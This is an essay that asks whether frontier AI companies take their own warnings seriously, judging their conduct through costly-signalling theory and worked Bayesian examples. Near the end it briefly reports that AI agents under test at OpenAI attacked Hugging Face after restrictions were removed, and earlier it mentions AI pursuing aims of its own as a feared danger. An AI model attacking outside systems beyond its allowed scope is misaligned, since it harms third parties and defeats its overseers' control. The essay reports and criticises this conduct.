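# Do frontier AI companies take the societal significance of their systems seriously? Judging them by their public behaviour

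## What the companies say about AI, and what taking it seriously would mean

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Mistral, a French company, competes with them, though its models are slightly less capable.

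Leaders of several of these companies have said that their technology could remake the economy, shift political power, cure diseases and possibly kill everyone. Few industries talk about their own products this way, so it is reasonable to ask whether the companies act as if they believe it. The answer depends on the company, the claim and what "taking it seriously" means.

### What their leaders have claimed

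The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, two co-founders of xAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

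The sentence is milder than its reputation suggests. People could sign it without thinking extinction was likely or near, and signing didn't commit them to doing anything. Some of the same people have gone further elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation.

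In January 2026 Amodei published the longest of these warnings, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in a datacentre around 2027. He saw five dangers in it. The AI might pursue aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to kill on a large scale. A state or a company might use it to seize power. It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. And the speed of change might bring harms that nobody has foreseen. Amodei thought AI of this kind could be one or two years away and that humanity's odds of coming through were good. He also wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and anyone judging him by his warnings has to take that into account.

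The claims about jobs are more specific. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he stood by the figure in the essay. He also thinks sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, which would double an economy every four to seven years. Altman has been vaguer and in a way bleaker. In *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Altman told an infrastructure conference in March that AI is upsetting the balance between workers and owners of capital, and that nobody knows what to do about it.

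Concentration of power worries nearly all of them, including those who disagree about extinction. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with a better one in which people at large hold that power. Amodei listed AI companies among the actors who might abuse the technology, after the Chinese Communist Party, the democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic states with large datacentres, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, regards control by a single government or company as the biggest risk and thinks the more common fears are overblown.

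The promised benefits are on the same scale as the dangers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Hassabis hopes to make drug discovery a thousand times more efficient at Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off that says it aims to "solve" disease. At an event co-hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. (AGI has no settled definition, but it roughly means AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.) Promises of benefit also count when judging whether a company takes AI seriously. A company that expects to end most disease but makes no effort over who gets the medicine is not taking its own forecast seriously.

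Two companies do not fit the pattern. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the stakes are high but expresses little alarm. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and called the rest of the decade the likely decisive period for the technology. A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he ranked superintelligence among the most important technologies in history but complained that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, rejects the catastrophic claims. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called the extreme risks science fiction and the talk about them a deliberate distraction, and said the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. By September, according to *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026), he was describing the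 American safety debate as cover for his competitors' carelessness, and Mistral had no plans to slow down.

The companies' claims also change over time. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term", and *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) found a wider retreat from the word across the industry, which it linked to the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. The alarm has since returned. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing AI development, and *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) remarked on Zuckerberg's silence. On 30 November, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman asked for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass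 people. A charge that a company ignores its own warnings therefore needs to date both the warning and the conduct.

### Belief, weight and action

A company is serious about AI's effects on society if its people believe the stakes are high, give that belief weight in their decisions, and act on it when doing so requires sacrifice. They can hold the belief without giving it weight, or do both without acting on it.

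Suppose a company's chief executive sincerely expects AI to wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Amodei points out that a business can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and that an AI company has some room to steer its customers towards the second use. If nobody at the company ever raises this when designing a product, setting a price or signing a customer, the forecast plays no part in what the company does, even though it is sincere.

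A company can also give a belief weight without acting on it. Suppose that a company's safety reviewers find a weakness in a new model and ask for a month's delay. The executives read the report, argue about it for a week and are inclined to agree. Then a rival announces a launch, and they release the model on schedule. One such decision proves little, since a consideration can carry real weight and still be outweighed. But if safety concerns are outweighed every time a delay would cost money, outsiders may fairly doubt that they carry much weight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the bleakest passage in Amodei's essay is about this pressure: there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, and he calls the prize a trap because it makes any restraint so hard to impose.

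Outsiders can learn more from expensive acts than from speeches. Economists call an act a costly signal when it would be too expensive for someone who lacked the belief it conveys. But such an act is evidence only of that particular belief. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping the pledge would cost them a great deal and would address the worry that AI will concentrate wealth in a few hands, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would hold back a model that might escape human control. OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power, made while its revenue was still relatively small, are harder to interpret. Altman explains them by a belief in "universal prosperity". That may be the reason, but an ordinary company that expected to dominate a large market would buy the computers too.

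### Consistency and adequacy

Critics often switch between complaining that a company does not live up to its own words and complaining that it does not do what the situation demands. The first is a test of consistency and the second a test of adequacy, and a company can pass either one while failing the other.

Zuckerberg has applied the consistency test to his rivals, writing that he can't see why people who think AI will put most workers out of a job and make humans matter far less "would rush to build that future". The question is fair, but it does not refute their position, because a person may dread an outcome and still think that staying out would not prevent it. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has given roughly that reason for competing. Whether or not the reason is a good one, it shows that someone can build AI and fear it without contradiction.

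Consistency is the easier yardstick to use because the companies' own statements are already public. But it puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Amodei's essay gives critics dozens of statements to check against Anthropic's conduct, while Mensch, who has dismissed the extreme risks, can train ever larger models without contradicting himself. A company could even improve its standing by saying less. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, suspects Altman of something similar. He told Goldman that Altman's retreat from the term AGI was a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI went on building more powerful models.

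The adequacy test closes that loophole. Mistral passes the consistency test on extreme risk, but it passes the adequacy test only if Mensch is right about that risk. If he is wrong, his sincerity does not make the company's precautions adequate. Conversely, a company whose executives exaggerate the danger might fall short of their rhetoric and still do everything the true danger calls for.

Judging whether a company's response is adequate requires an estimate of the true danger. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence could be fatal. They start from a chance of about 10% that AI causes human extinction, which they say is close to the view of many experts. They then compare this with risks that society already manages. Regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere insist on stringent precautions against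 accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts both the 10% figure and regulators' ordinary practice must conclude that it is unacceptable to continue building superintelligence under present conditions.

The comparison is powerful for those who accept the number. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. But engineers can base estimates of reactor failure on component tests and decades of operation, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. In a 2023 survey that the same paper cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures how worried researchers are,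 and someone who thinks they are badly mistaken will expect much less of the companies.

Scher and colleagues favour an international halt, which no company can deliver. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A single company can therefore only be fairly judged against what it could do in its position, which is less than the world needs but may still be a good deal more than the company is doing.

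### Whose belief counts

A company's founders, directors, employees and investors may believe quite different things, although the discussion so far has treated each company as having a single view. Three months after Zuckerberg complained about doom, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of AI. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quoted him rejecting any "handover" of society to machines and criticising the industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable. OpenAI's leaders also differ, though less sharply. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, wants to hand control to AI, but that they disagree about how great the risks are and which safeguards are needed. OpenAI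 also hosts a blog on how a free society can guard against concentrated power. Dean Ball opened it with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which states that posts convey their authors' views and not the organisation's.

Investors may want something different. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had a strong interest in OpenAI's non-profit board not declaring that the company had achieved AGI, whatever the directors believed. Under an agreement that Goldman described in August 2025, Microsoft would lose some access to OpenAI's future technology if the board made that declaration. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pressing to remove the clause.

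A sincere warning from one executive, or from a hundred employees, is weaker evidence that a company takes AI seriously than it seems. The beliefs that matter most are those of whoever sets the release date, the budget or the company's position on a bill, and those people may not be the ones giving the warnings.

### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can't see what people at AI companies believe, so they have to judge by conduct. Products are the most visible part of that conduct, since anyone can try them. Policies come next, because companies publish principles, safety rules and test results, and outsiders can compare dated versions over time. Altman has promised that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, and outsiders can check whether it is. Budgets are only partly visible. The public hears about new datacentres and funding rounds, but seldom learns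 how a company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

Releases, lobbying and departures provide only partial evidence of how seriously a company takes AI. When OpenAI cancelled its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, Constantin could report the decision and the company's stated reason, a failure to meet its safety standards, but no reporter could observe how executives weighed that failure against the lost sales. Public testimony and positions on bills are open to inspection, while private conversations with officials usually are not. Departures can be revealing, as when a researcher left Anthropic that same month, accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives". But people who resign in protest don't represent the whole workforce, and colleagues who share the worry and stay, or who think it nonsense, rarely issue statements.

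Restraint is especially hard to observe. Unlike a launch, a company's decision to quietly drop a project on safety grounds is invisible to outsiders, and executives who do publicise their restraint choose which examples to share. According to Landymore, Amodei disclosed at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Hardly anyone outside the company would have known about the delay if he hadn't disclosed it.

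## How conduct can be evidence of belief

An outsider might one day confirm, by talking to staff or suppliers, that Anthropic delayed its training run, but nobody can inspect Amodei's reasons for the delay. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considered two companies that publish the same ethical commitments, one because its leaders mean them and the other because they appeal to customers and regulators. Rosenstock concluded that observers cannot tell these companies apart by their intentions, which nobody can detect. Observers can instead look for acts that the insincere company would find harder or less worthwhile.

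### Why words say little

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it when it is false. A careless company can announce that safety is its highest priority as easily as a careful one can, and it has at least as much to gain, so the announcement tells a reader almost nothing about which kind of company made it. People who want the same thing can rely on cheap talk because neither has a reason to mislead the other, but an AI company benefits from a reputation for caution whether or not it deserves one.

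Free signals also tend to become less informative over time. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes freelancing platforms that let workers state, at no charge, how many hours a week they were available. At first, workers who claimed plenty of time were more likely to sign contracts. But because the claim was free and employers liked it, 88.6% of workers eventually claimed 30 hours or more, however busy they were. Those workers accepted invitations barely more often than the ones who said they had little time.

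The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a signal can be credible. In his model, employers can infer something about a graduate from a degree even if students learn nothing useful, because able students find degrees easier to get. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, similarly treats signals as credible so far as some senders need more knowledge or effort than others to produce them. Rosenstock borrows a similar example from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator leaps high in the air, and a slow gazelle can't copy the leap. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but harmless frogs can and do copy them.

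An act distinguishes serious companies from others only if it is worth doing for the serious ones and not for the others. Expense alone is not enough, as OpenAI's purchases of computing power illustrate.

### Four ways of paying for a signal

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. They wrote mainly for policymakers, and two of their three case studies concern governments. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender doesn't follow through. They describe four mechanisms, which match those in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a paper on international relations. Quek derived the four by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct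 changes it.

A company ties its hands when it makes a promise that carries a penalty only if broken, such as a public commitment to test AI models. Breaking that commitment brings embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. This works only if somebody notices the breach and minds, and if the company can't quietly rewrite the promise beforehand. Anthropic loosened a commitment of this kind in February 2026, when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

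A sunk cost is money a company spends up front and cannot recover. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of large investments in facilities for testing AI. Such a facility is good evidence that a company wants to know what its models can do, but weaker evidence that it will act on an unwelcome result.

Installment costs fall due in the future, whatever happens. Examples include regular verification of AI systems and accounting for the use of AI chips in datacentres. A company that lets inspectors count its chips every quarter, for instance, takes on a recurring expense. Quek points out that the sender may stop paying installment costs, a weakness that sunk costs don't have. A chip-counting agreement may therefore need a penalty clause, which would also tie the company's hands.

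A company incurs reducible costs when it pays now but can recover the money by doing what it said it would do. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. CSET's report gives the example of investing in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine. A company that intends to check its models carefully will recover the money because the research makes checking cheaper. If it would recover the money even without careful checking, say because interpretable models sell better, the investment is much weaker evidence of its intentions.

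Most real signals mix these mechanisms. Quek notes that when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A company's testing laboratory also involves both, because the company pays for the building once and for the staff every month.

Quek also tested how people respond to the four mechanisms. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country had threatened another with war over some territory, and to rate how likely it was to carry out the threat. He varied the mechanism and the cost of the threat, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the mechanisms, participants found a threat with a cost of 2 no more credible than one with a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 raised credibility. Reducible costs raised it even at 2. The experiment measured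 what people find convincing, which need not be what is true. In an earlier game that Quek ran, players with strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was evidence of resolve, but their opponents gave way just as often without one.

### Claude, ChatGPT and a dispute on OpenAI's board

The best-known passage of *Decoding Intentions* compares product launches by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a modest research preview, built on a model that its business customers were already using. Its success alarmed competitors, and Google set up a "green lane" to speed products through internal review. Four months later OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-4, with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the tests behind it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that the card had served researchers well but had done less to persuade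 a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. *Decoding Intentions* credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had set off, and classes the revenue it gave up as an installment cost.

Amodei gives much the same account. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* adds that he thinks this decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

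Anthropic gave up a great deal, but it learned how much only afterwards. A signal's strength depends on what the sender expected to lose, and in 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be worth so much. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less.

The report's treatment of the case is also circular. It states that Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry and not to win back the lost revenue through a larger market share later, but the motive is what an outsider is trying to find out. If Anthropic expected a reputation for caution to attract customers and recruits, it could hope to recover part of the cost. The delay still counts in Anthropic's favour, but less than the report suggests.

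ChatGPT's release is hard to interpret for a different reason. OpenAI did not mean it as a signal, and Willison notes that the company mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged. Because the underlying model was already available, OpenAI's executives could have believed that adding a chat interface created little extra danger. The launch did speed up the race, but they did not foresee this, so it is poor evidence of what they believed beforehand.

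Toner and Altman were two of OpenAI's six directors when the paper came out. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times article, recounts what followed. While the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI collected data, Altman phoned Toner to tell her the paper "could cause problems". She called it merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, which he accepted. He then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her, adding that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. People with knowledge of the conversations said he also told other directors that their colleague Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told them this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

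The board dismissed Altman that November. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within days, and Toner lost her seat. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Toner said the four directors who fired him had come to feel they could not believe what he told them. She has also said that the press overplayed the paper, because the directors were already discussing his removal when it caused trouble. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley gave evidence about the episode at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it treats the deception as fact. Under cross-examination, Altman answered questions about his truthfulness by calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (The Mendocino Voice). According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, but it was deciding Musk's claims, not who had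 said what about Toner.

Signalling theory supports Altman's remark about criticism from directors. A director who praises a competitor risks her position, so readers have more reason to believe her than the competitor itself. But his annoyance is weak evidence of how he regards AI risk, because the head of any company under federal investigation might have made the same phone call. The disputed claim that he misled the board about McCauley matters more. The board's job was to hold OpenAI to its mission, so an executive who deceived it would be weakening a constraint the company had placed on itself.

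### How far an act should move an observer

Probability theory has a rule for weighing an act. Write S for "this company is serious about the danger" and A for the act. Then:

posterior odds of S = prior odds of S × P(A given S) ÷ P(A given not S)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The prior odds are the observer's odds that the company is serious before learning of the act, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is P(A given S), the probability that a serious company would do A, divided by the probability that a company that isn't serious would do A. The act is evidence of seriousness if the ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a dramatic act is not evidence either way.

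The two cases below are illustrative, and all their numbers are invented.

Suppose a chatbot company launches an advertising product, and an observer is initially 50% confident that the company takes the societal significance of its systems seriously. The observer estimates that 95% of companies that aren't serious would launch the product in its position, as would 80% of serious ones, since they need revenue too. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the observer's confidence to 46%. Critics who cite OpenAI's consumer products as proof that it doesn't believe its own warnings need a much lower ratio, so they have to explain why a company that believed those warnings wouldn't have sold such products.

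They may be able to, because the details of an act can greatly change the ratio. Suppose the firm's own researchers had warned that the advertising would exploit lonely users, and the firm launched it unchanged. The observer might now put the probability of this conduct at 20% for a serious firm and 60% for one that isn't. The ratio drops to one third, and a 50% probability that the firm is serious falls to 25%.

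Now suppose that a firm delays a profitable model for two months and says that it needs the time for safety work. Such a delay would be expensive. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies earn their margins in the few months before competitors catch up with a new model, so every week of delay shortens that period. The observer guesses that a serious firm would delay a given model 30% of the time and any other firm 5% of the time, mostly because of ordinary technical trouble. The ratio is 6, which raises the observer's probability that the firm is serious from 50% to 86%. The delay is strong evidence even though, on these numbers, a serious firm usually wouldn't do it. A sceptic who began at 10% and accepted the same ratio would end up at 40%.

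If the firm had released the model on time instead, the ratio would have been 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, and the observer's estimate would have fallen from 50% to 42%. One punctual launch is weak evidence against a firm, but six in a row, treated as independent evidence, would lower the estimate from 50% to about 14%.

Nobody knows these probabilities for any real company, and an observer who already dislikes a company can choose numbers that support that view. But under the rule, someone who says that a launch proves a company's cynicism has to say how often a sincere company would have done the same, and other people can then dispute the estimate.

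### What spoils the inference

For any signal, Rosenstock proposes asking how easily a company could fake it, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes over time. The delay used as an example has problems on all three points.

A company could easily fake a safety delay by announcing a model for April when it expects to finish in June, then postponing it. Outsiders should be more impressed if the company had signed customers for April and had to compensate them. Rosenstock observes that making a signal costly serves much the same purpose as making it hard to fake, provided that honest companies can still bear the cost.

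Context matters, first, because companies have many reasons for what they do. A firm might delay a model because a new law requires extra tests, because a scandal has made customers nervous, or because it wants to attract an investor who likes caution. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model and later put it on general sale with added guardrails, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the episode a way of playing the media. Such motives make the evidence weaker but not worthless. Suppose they would lead any firm, serious or not, to delay 20% of its models instead of 5%, and that concern about safety still adds 25 percentage points for a serious firm. A serious firm then delays 45% of its models and any other firm 20%, so the ratio falls from 6 to 2.25, and the observer ends up 69% confident that the firm is serious instead of 86%.

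Constraints can hide what a company would prefer to do. Rosenstock notes that if careful development costs more than careless development, even well-meaning companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each does better by rushing, whatever the others do. According to Axios, Hassabis has warned that such "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. In such a race, a frightened company may behave just like an indifferent one, so its punctual launches are next to no evidence of its beliefs. Its choices are better evidence when competition constrains them less. For example, spending an afternoon fixing a known flaw would barely help competitors, so a company that leaves the flaw alone can't blame the race. Constraints can also make a company look better than it is, as when it runs short of chips and describes the resulting pause as caution.

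Companies also choose what outsiders see. Rosenstock describes how a firm can mislead without saying anything untrue, by advertising a good score on one test and omitting bad scores on related ones, because readers assume they have heard what matters. Firms can report delays selectively too. Suppose the firm in the example has prepared ten models and announces one delay without saying what happened with the other nine. At 5% per model, a firm that isn't serious has a 40% chance of at least one delay to report, while a serious firm, at 30% per model, has a 97% chance. The ratio between those chances is about 2.4, compared with 6 for a single randomly chosen model. An observer who treats the reported delay as a randomly chosen decision will give the firm far too much credit.

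The same act can become weaker evidence over time. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and the story of the colonial officials in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras and thereby encouraged people to breed them. If regulators or journalists began to reward delayed launches, companies would learn to build delays into their schedules, and the 5% in the example would rise. When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, few people outside the field gave companies credit for restraint. The same decision today would win much more praise and would therefore be weaker evidence. An observer can partly guard against this by drawing on many kinds of conduct, since a company will find it harder to stage all of them than one.

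Even then, several acts may amount to only one piece of evidence. Suppose that the firm that delayed its model also publishes its safety tests, which alone would have a ratio of 3, and hires a new head of safety, with a ratio of 2. Multiplying 6 by 3 by 2 gives 36, which would take the observer from 50% to 97%. But multiplication in this form is legitimate only if the acts are independent once the observer has settled whether the firm is serious. Otherwise the calculation for two acts, A and B, is:

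ratio for A and B together = [P(A given S) ÷ P(A given not S)] × [P(B given A and S) ÷ P(B given A and not S)]

If one meeting produced the delay, the publication and the appointment, any firm that did the first would almost certainly have done the other two. The later terms are therefore close to 1, so the observer should stay near 86%. The same caution applies to evidence against a company. If one competitor's progress explains all six of a firm's on-time launches, they are closer to one decision than to six, and the fall to 14% is much too steep.

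## The view that the warnings are salesmanship

Many critics of the AI industry would call this investigation unnecessary. They think executives warn that AI could end the world in order to sell it, since people will pay a lot for a technology that powerful. A commentary in Fortune (2024) accused the industry of pretending to be close to an AI that was about to kill everyone.

The accusation became much more common two years later. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, but many people thought it was. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026)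 argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, interpreted insiders' warnings of extinction as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

A warning can bring in money even if the speaker means it, so critics who want to show that the companies aren't serious also have to show that the warnings are insincere. The best attempt to do so starts from OpenAI's products.

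### Inferring disbelief from products

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, made this argument in 2025. OpenAI had just released Sora 2, a model that turns written descriptions into videos, along with a social app, also called Sora, that resembled TikTok. Altman had also suggested that ChatGPT might soon offer erotica to adults. Not long before, as Newport noted in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* (2025), Altman had been comparing the release of GPT-5 to the first test of an atomic bomb. The argument runs as follows:

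1. A company that believed its technology would soon run large parts of the economy would not chase small profits by selling advertising beside silly videos or by offering erotica.
2. OpenAI was chasing those profits.
3. So OpenAI no longer believed that its technology would soon run large parts of the economy.

Newport thought OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars hoping to produce the most consequential invention in modern history, and had then realised that what it had made was impressive but couldn't transform the world by itself.

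This is an argument that OpenAI had stopped believing in the significance of its technology, not that it never had. Newport quotes a 2021 essay in which Altman predicted that software able to think and learn would shift power from workers to the owners of capital. Altman could have been sincere when he wrote that, even if Newport's argument is correct. If Newport was right, only what OpenAI's leaders said after they stopped believing was salesmanship. Newport also mentions Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs, but Sora wasn't Amodei's product, so it can't show what he believed.

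The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the first is the weaker of the two. A company that expects to build the most important technology in history also expects to need a huge number of chips, and someone has to pay for them. It therefore has as much reason to sell advertising as a company that expects only modest progress, and perhaps more, since the latter could make do with fewer chips. "Soon" can also mean in a few years, and an executive who thinks AI will do most office work in three years still has to pay the electricity bill until then.

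This reply works better for advertising than for Sora. Newport observed that generating video is expensive. A subscriber paying $20 a month could make up to 50 low-resolution clips, while TikTok costs so much less to run that it can stay free and pay its creators. One reader commented under the post that the app was a desperate cash grab that would never turn a profit. Another asked how it could be both, which is a problem for both sides. If Sora lost money, OpenAI was not making the quick profit Newport supposed, but Sora wasn't helping to pay for chips either. It was using chips, and a company that thinks it is racing towards superintelligence shouldn't have many to spare.

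A believer might still have launched Sora to win an audience before a competitor did, or to learn from training a video model. But an ambitious consumer company with no views about superintelligence would have had the same reasons and less to lose. The launch is therefore some evidence for Newport's conclusion, but far from the proof that his first premise would provide if true.

OpenAI dropped its plan to offer erotica in late March 2026, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports why. xAI's chatbot Grok had generated illegal sexual images of children, which alarmed OpenAI's investors. OpenAI's teams were worried about safety, and ChatGPT's age prediction had an error rate above 10%, so minors might have got through. Any large company might have cancelled a product for those reasons, whatever it thought about the future of humanity, so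 the cancellation does little to show that OpenAI takes its grander warnings seriously. It does count against the most quotable line in Newport's post, that Altman was "betting his company" on advertising beside AI slop and on computer-generated pornography, because a company that had staked its future on erotica would have fought harder for it.

Newport doubted that Sora would last, but said that what mattered was that OpenAI had released it at all. He was right to set aside whether it would survive, since a company might close an expensive video app because it loses money or to free chips for a more powerful model, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

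Newport has since explained OpenAI's behaviour in nearly the opposite way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) called the experiments reckless. He wrote that OpenAI had added dangerous features to its agents, removed restrictions and run them with poor containment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it regarded as a milestone towards superintelligence. He allowed that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public might have added to the pressure. But the more he talked to people connected to the companies, the more he thought that their commitment to futurist ideas "is what really drives" much of their irresponsible behaviour.

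Newport still says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough, but he has changed his view of whether OpenAI believes what it says. In 2025 he inferred from its products that the company had stopped believing, and in 2026 he blamed its recklessness on how firmly its people believe. He doesn't mention the earlier post, and both judgements could be right if OpenAI stopped believing in 2025 and started again as its models improved. If they do conflict, the later one deserves more weight, because he based it on conversations with people close to the companies and the earlier one on an app. Newport is no less critical of the companies than before, and David Karpf, another critic, likewise grants that insiders believe what they say but denies that anyone should trust them.

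### Danger as an advertisement

Other critics don't need the executives to be insincere. Michael Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, argued in October 2026 that extinction warnings work as advertising whatever the speaker has in mind. As Serazio (2026) put it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Set out in steps, the argument is:

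1. Companies as valuable as the leading AI companies need customers and investors to believe that they are selling something immensely powerful.
2. Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out humanity.
3. So warnings of extinction help AI companies to sell their products and their shares.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock-market launches that might value them at around a trillion dollars, so they had good reason to want to impress investors. But Serazio grants that the risks can be real, and thinks warnings from Amodei and Coxon are part of the sale, "intentional or not".

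The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, had made a broader version of the argument in 2025. It was mainly concerned with promises of AGI, which it regards as central to the companies' pitch for investment:

1. The leading companies' method is to keep adding data and computing power, so they need a continuous supply of investment.
2. Investors will keep supplying it only if they expect something far better than today's flawed models.
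3. Talk of imminent AGI creates that expectation, and so do warnings about its dangers, because they also portray AI as all-powerful.
4. So both kinds of talk keep money flowing to the companies.

Governments are part of the audience too. The AI Now Institute argues that fear of a dangerous technology turns easily into fear that China will get it first, and so into support for American companies. It cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on an AI research programme called the Strategic Computing Initiative. The programme promised new military capabilities at a time of anxiety about Japan, and failed to meet its own goals. The precedent shows that hopes of general machine intelligence can attract a lot of money that the results don't justify. It also shows that the prospect of new weapons and a foreign rival can be enough to secure that money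 without any talk of extinction.

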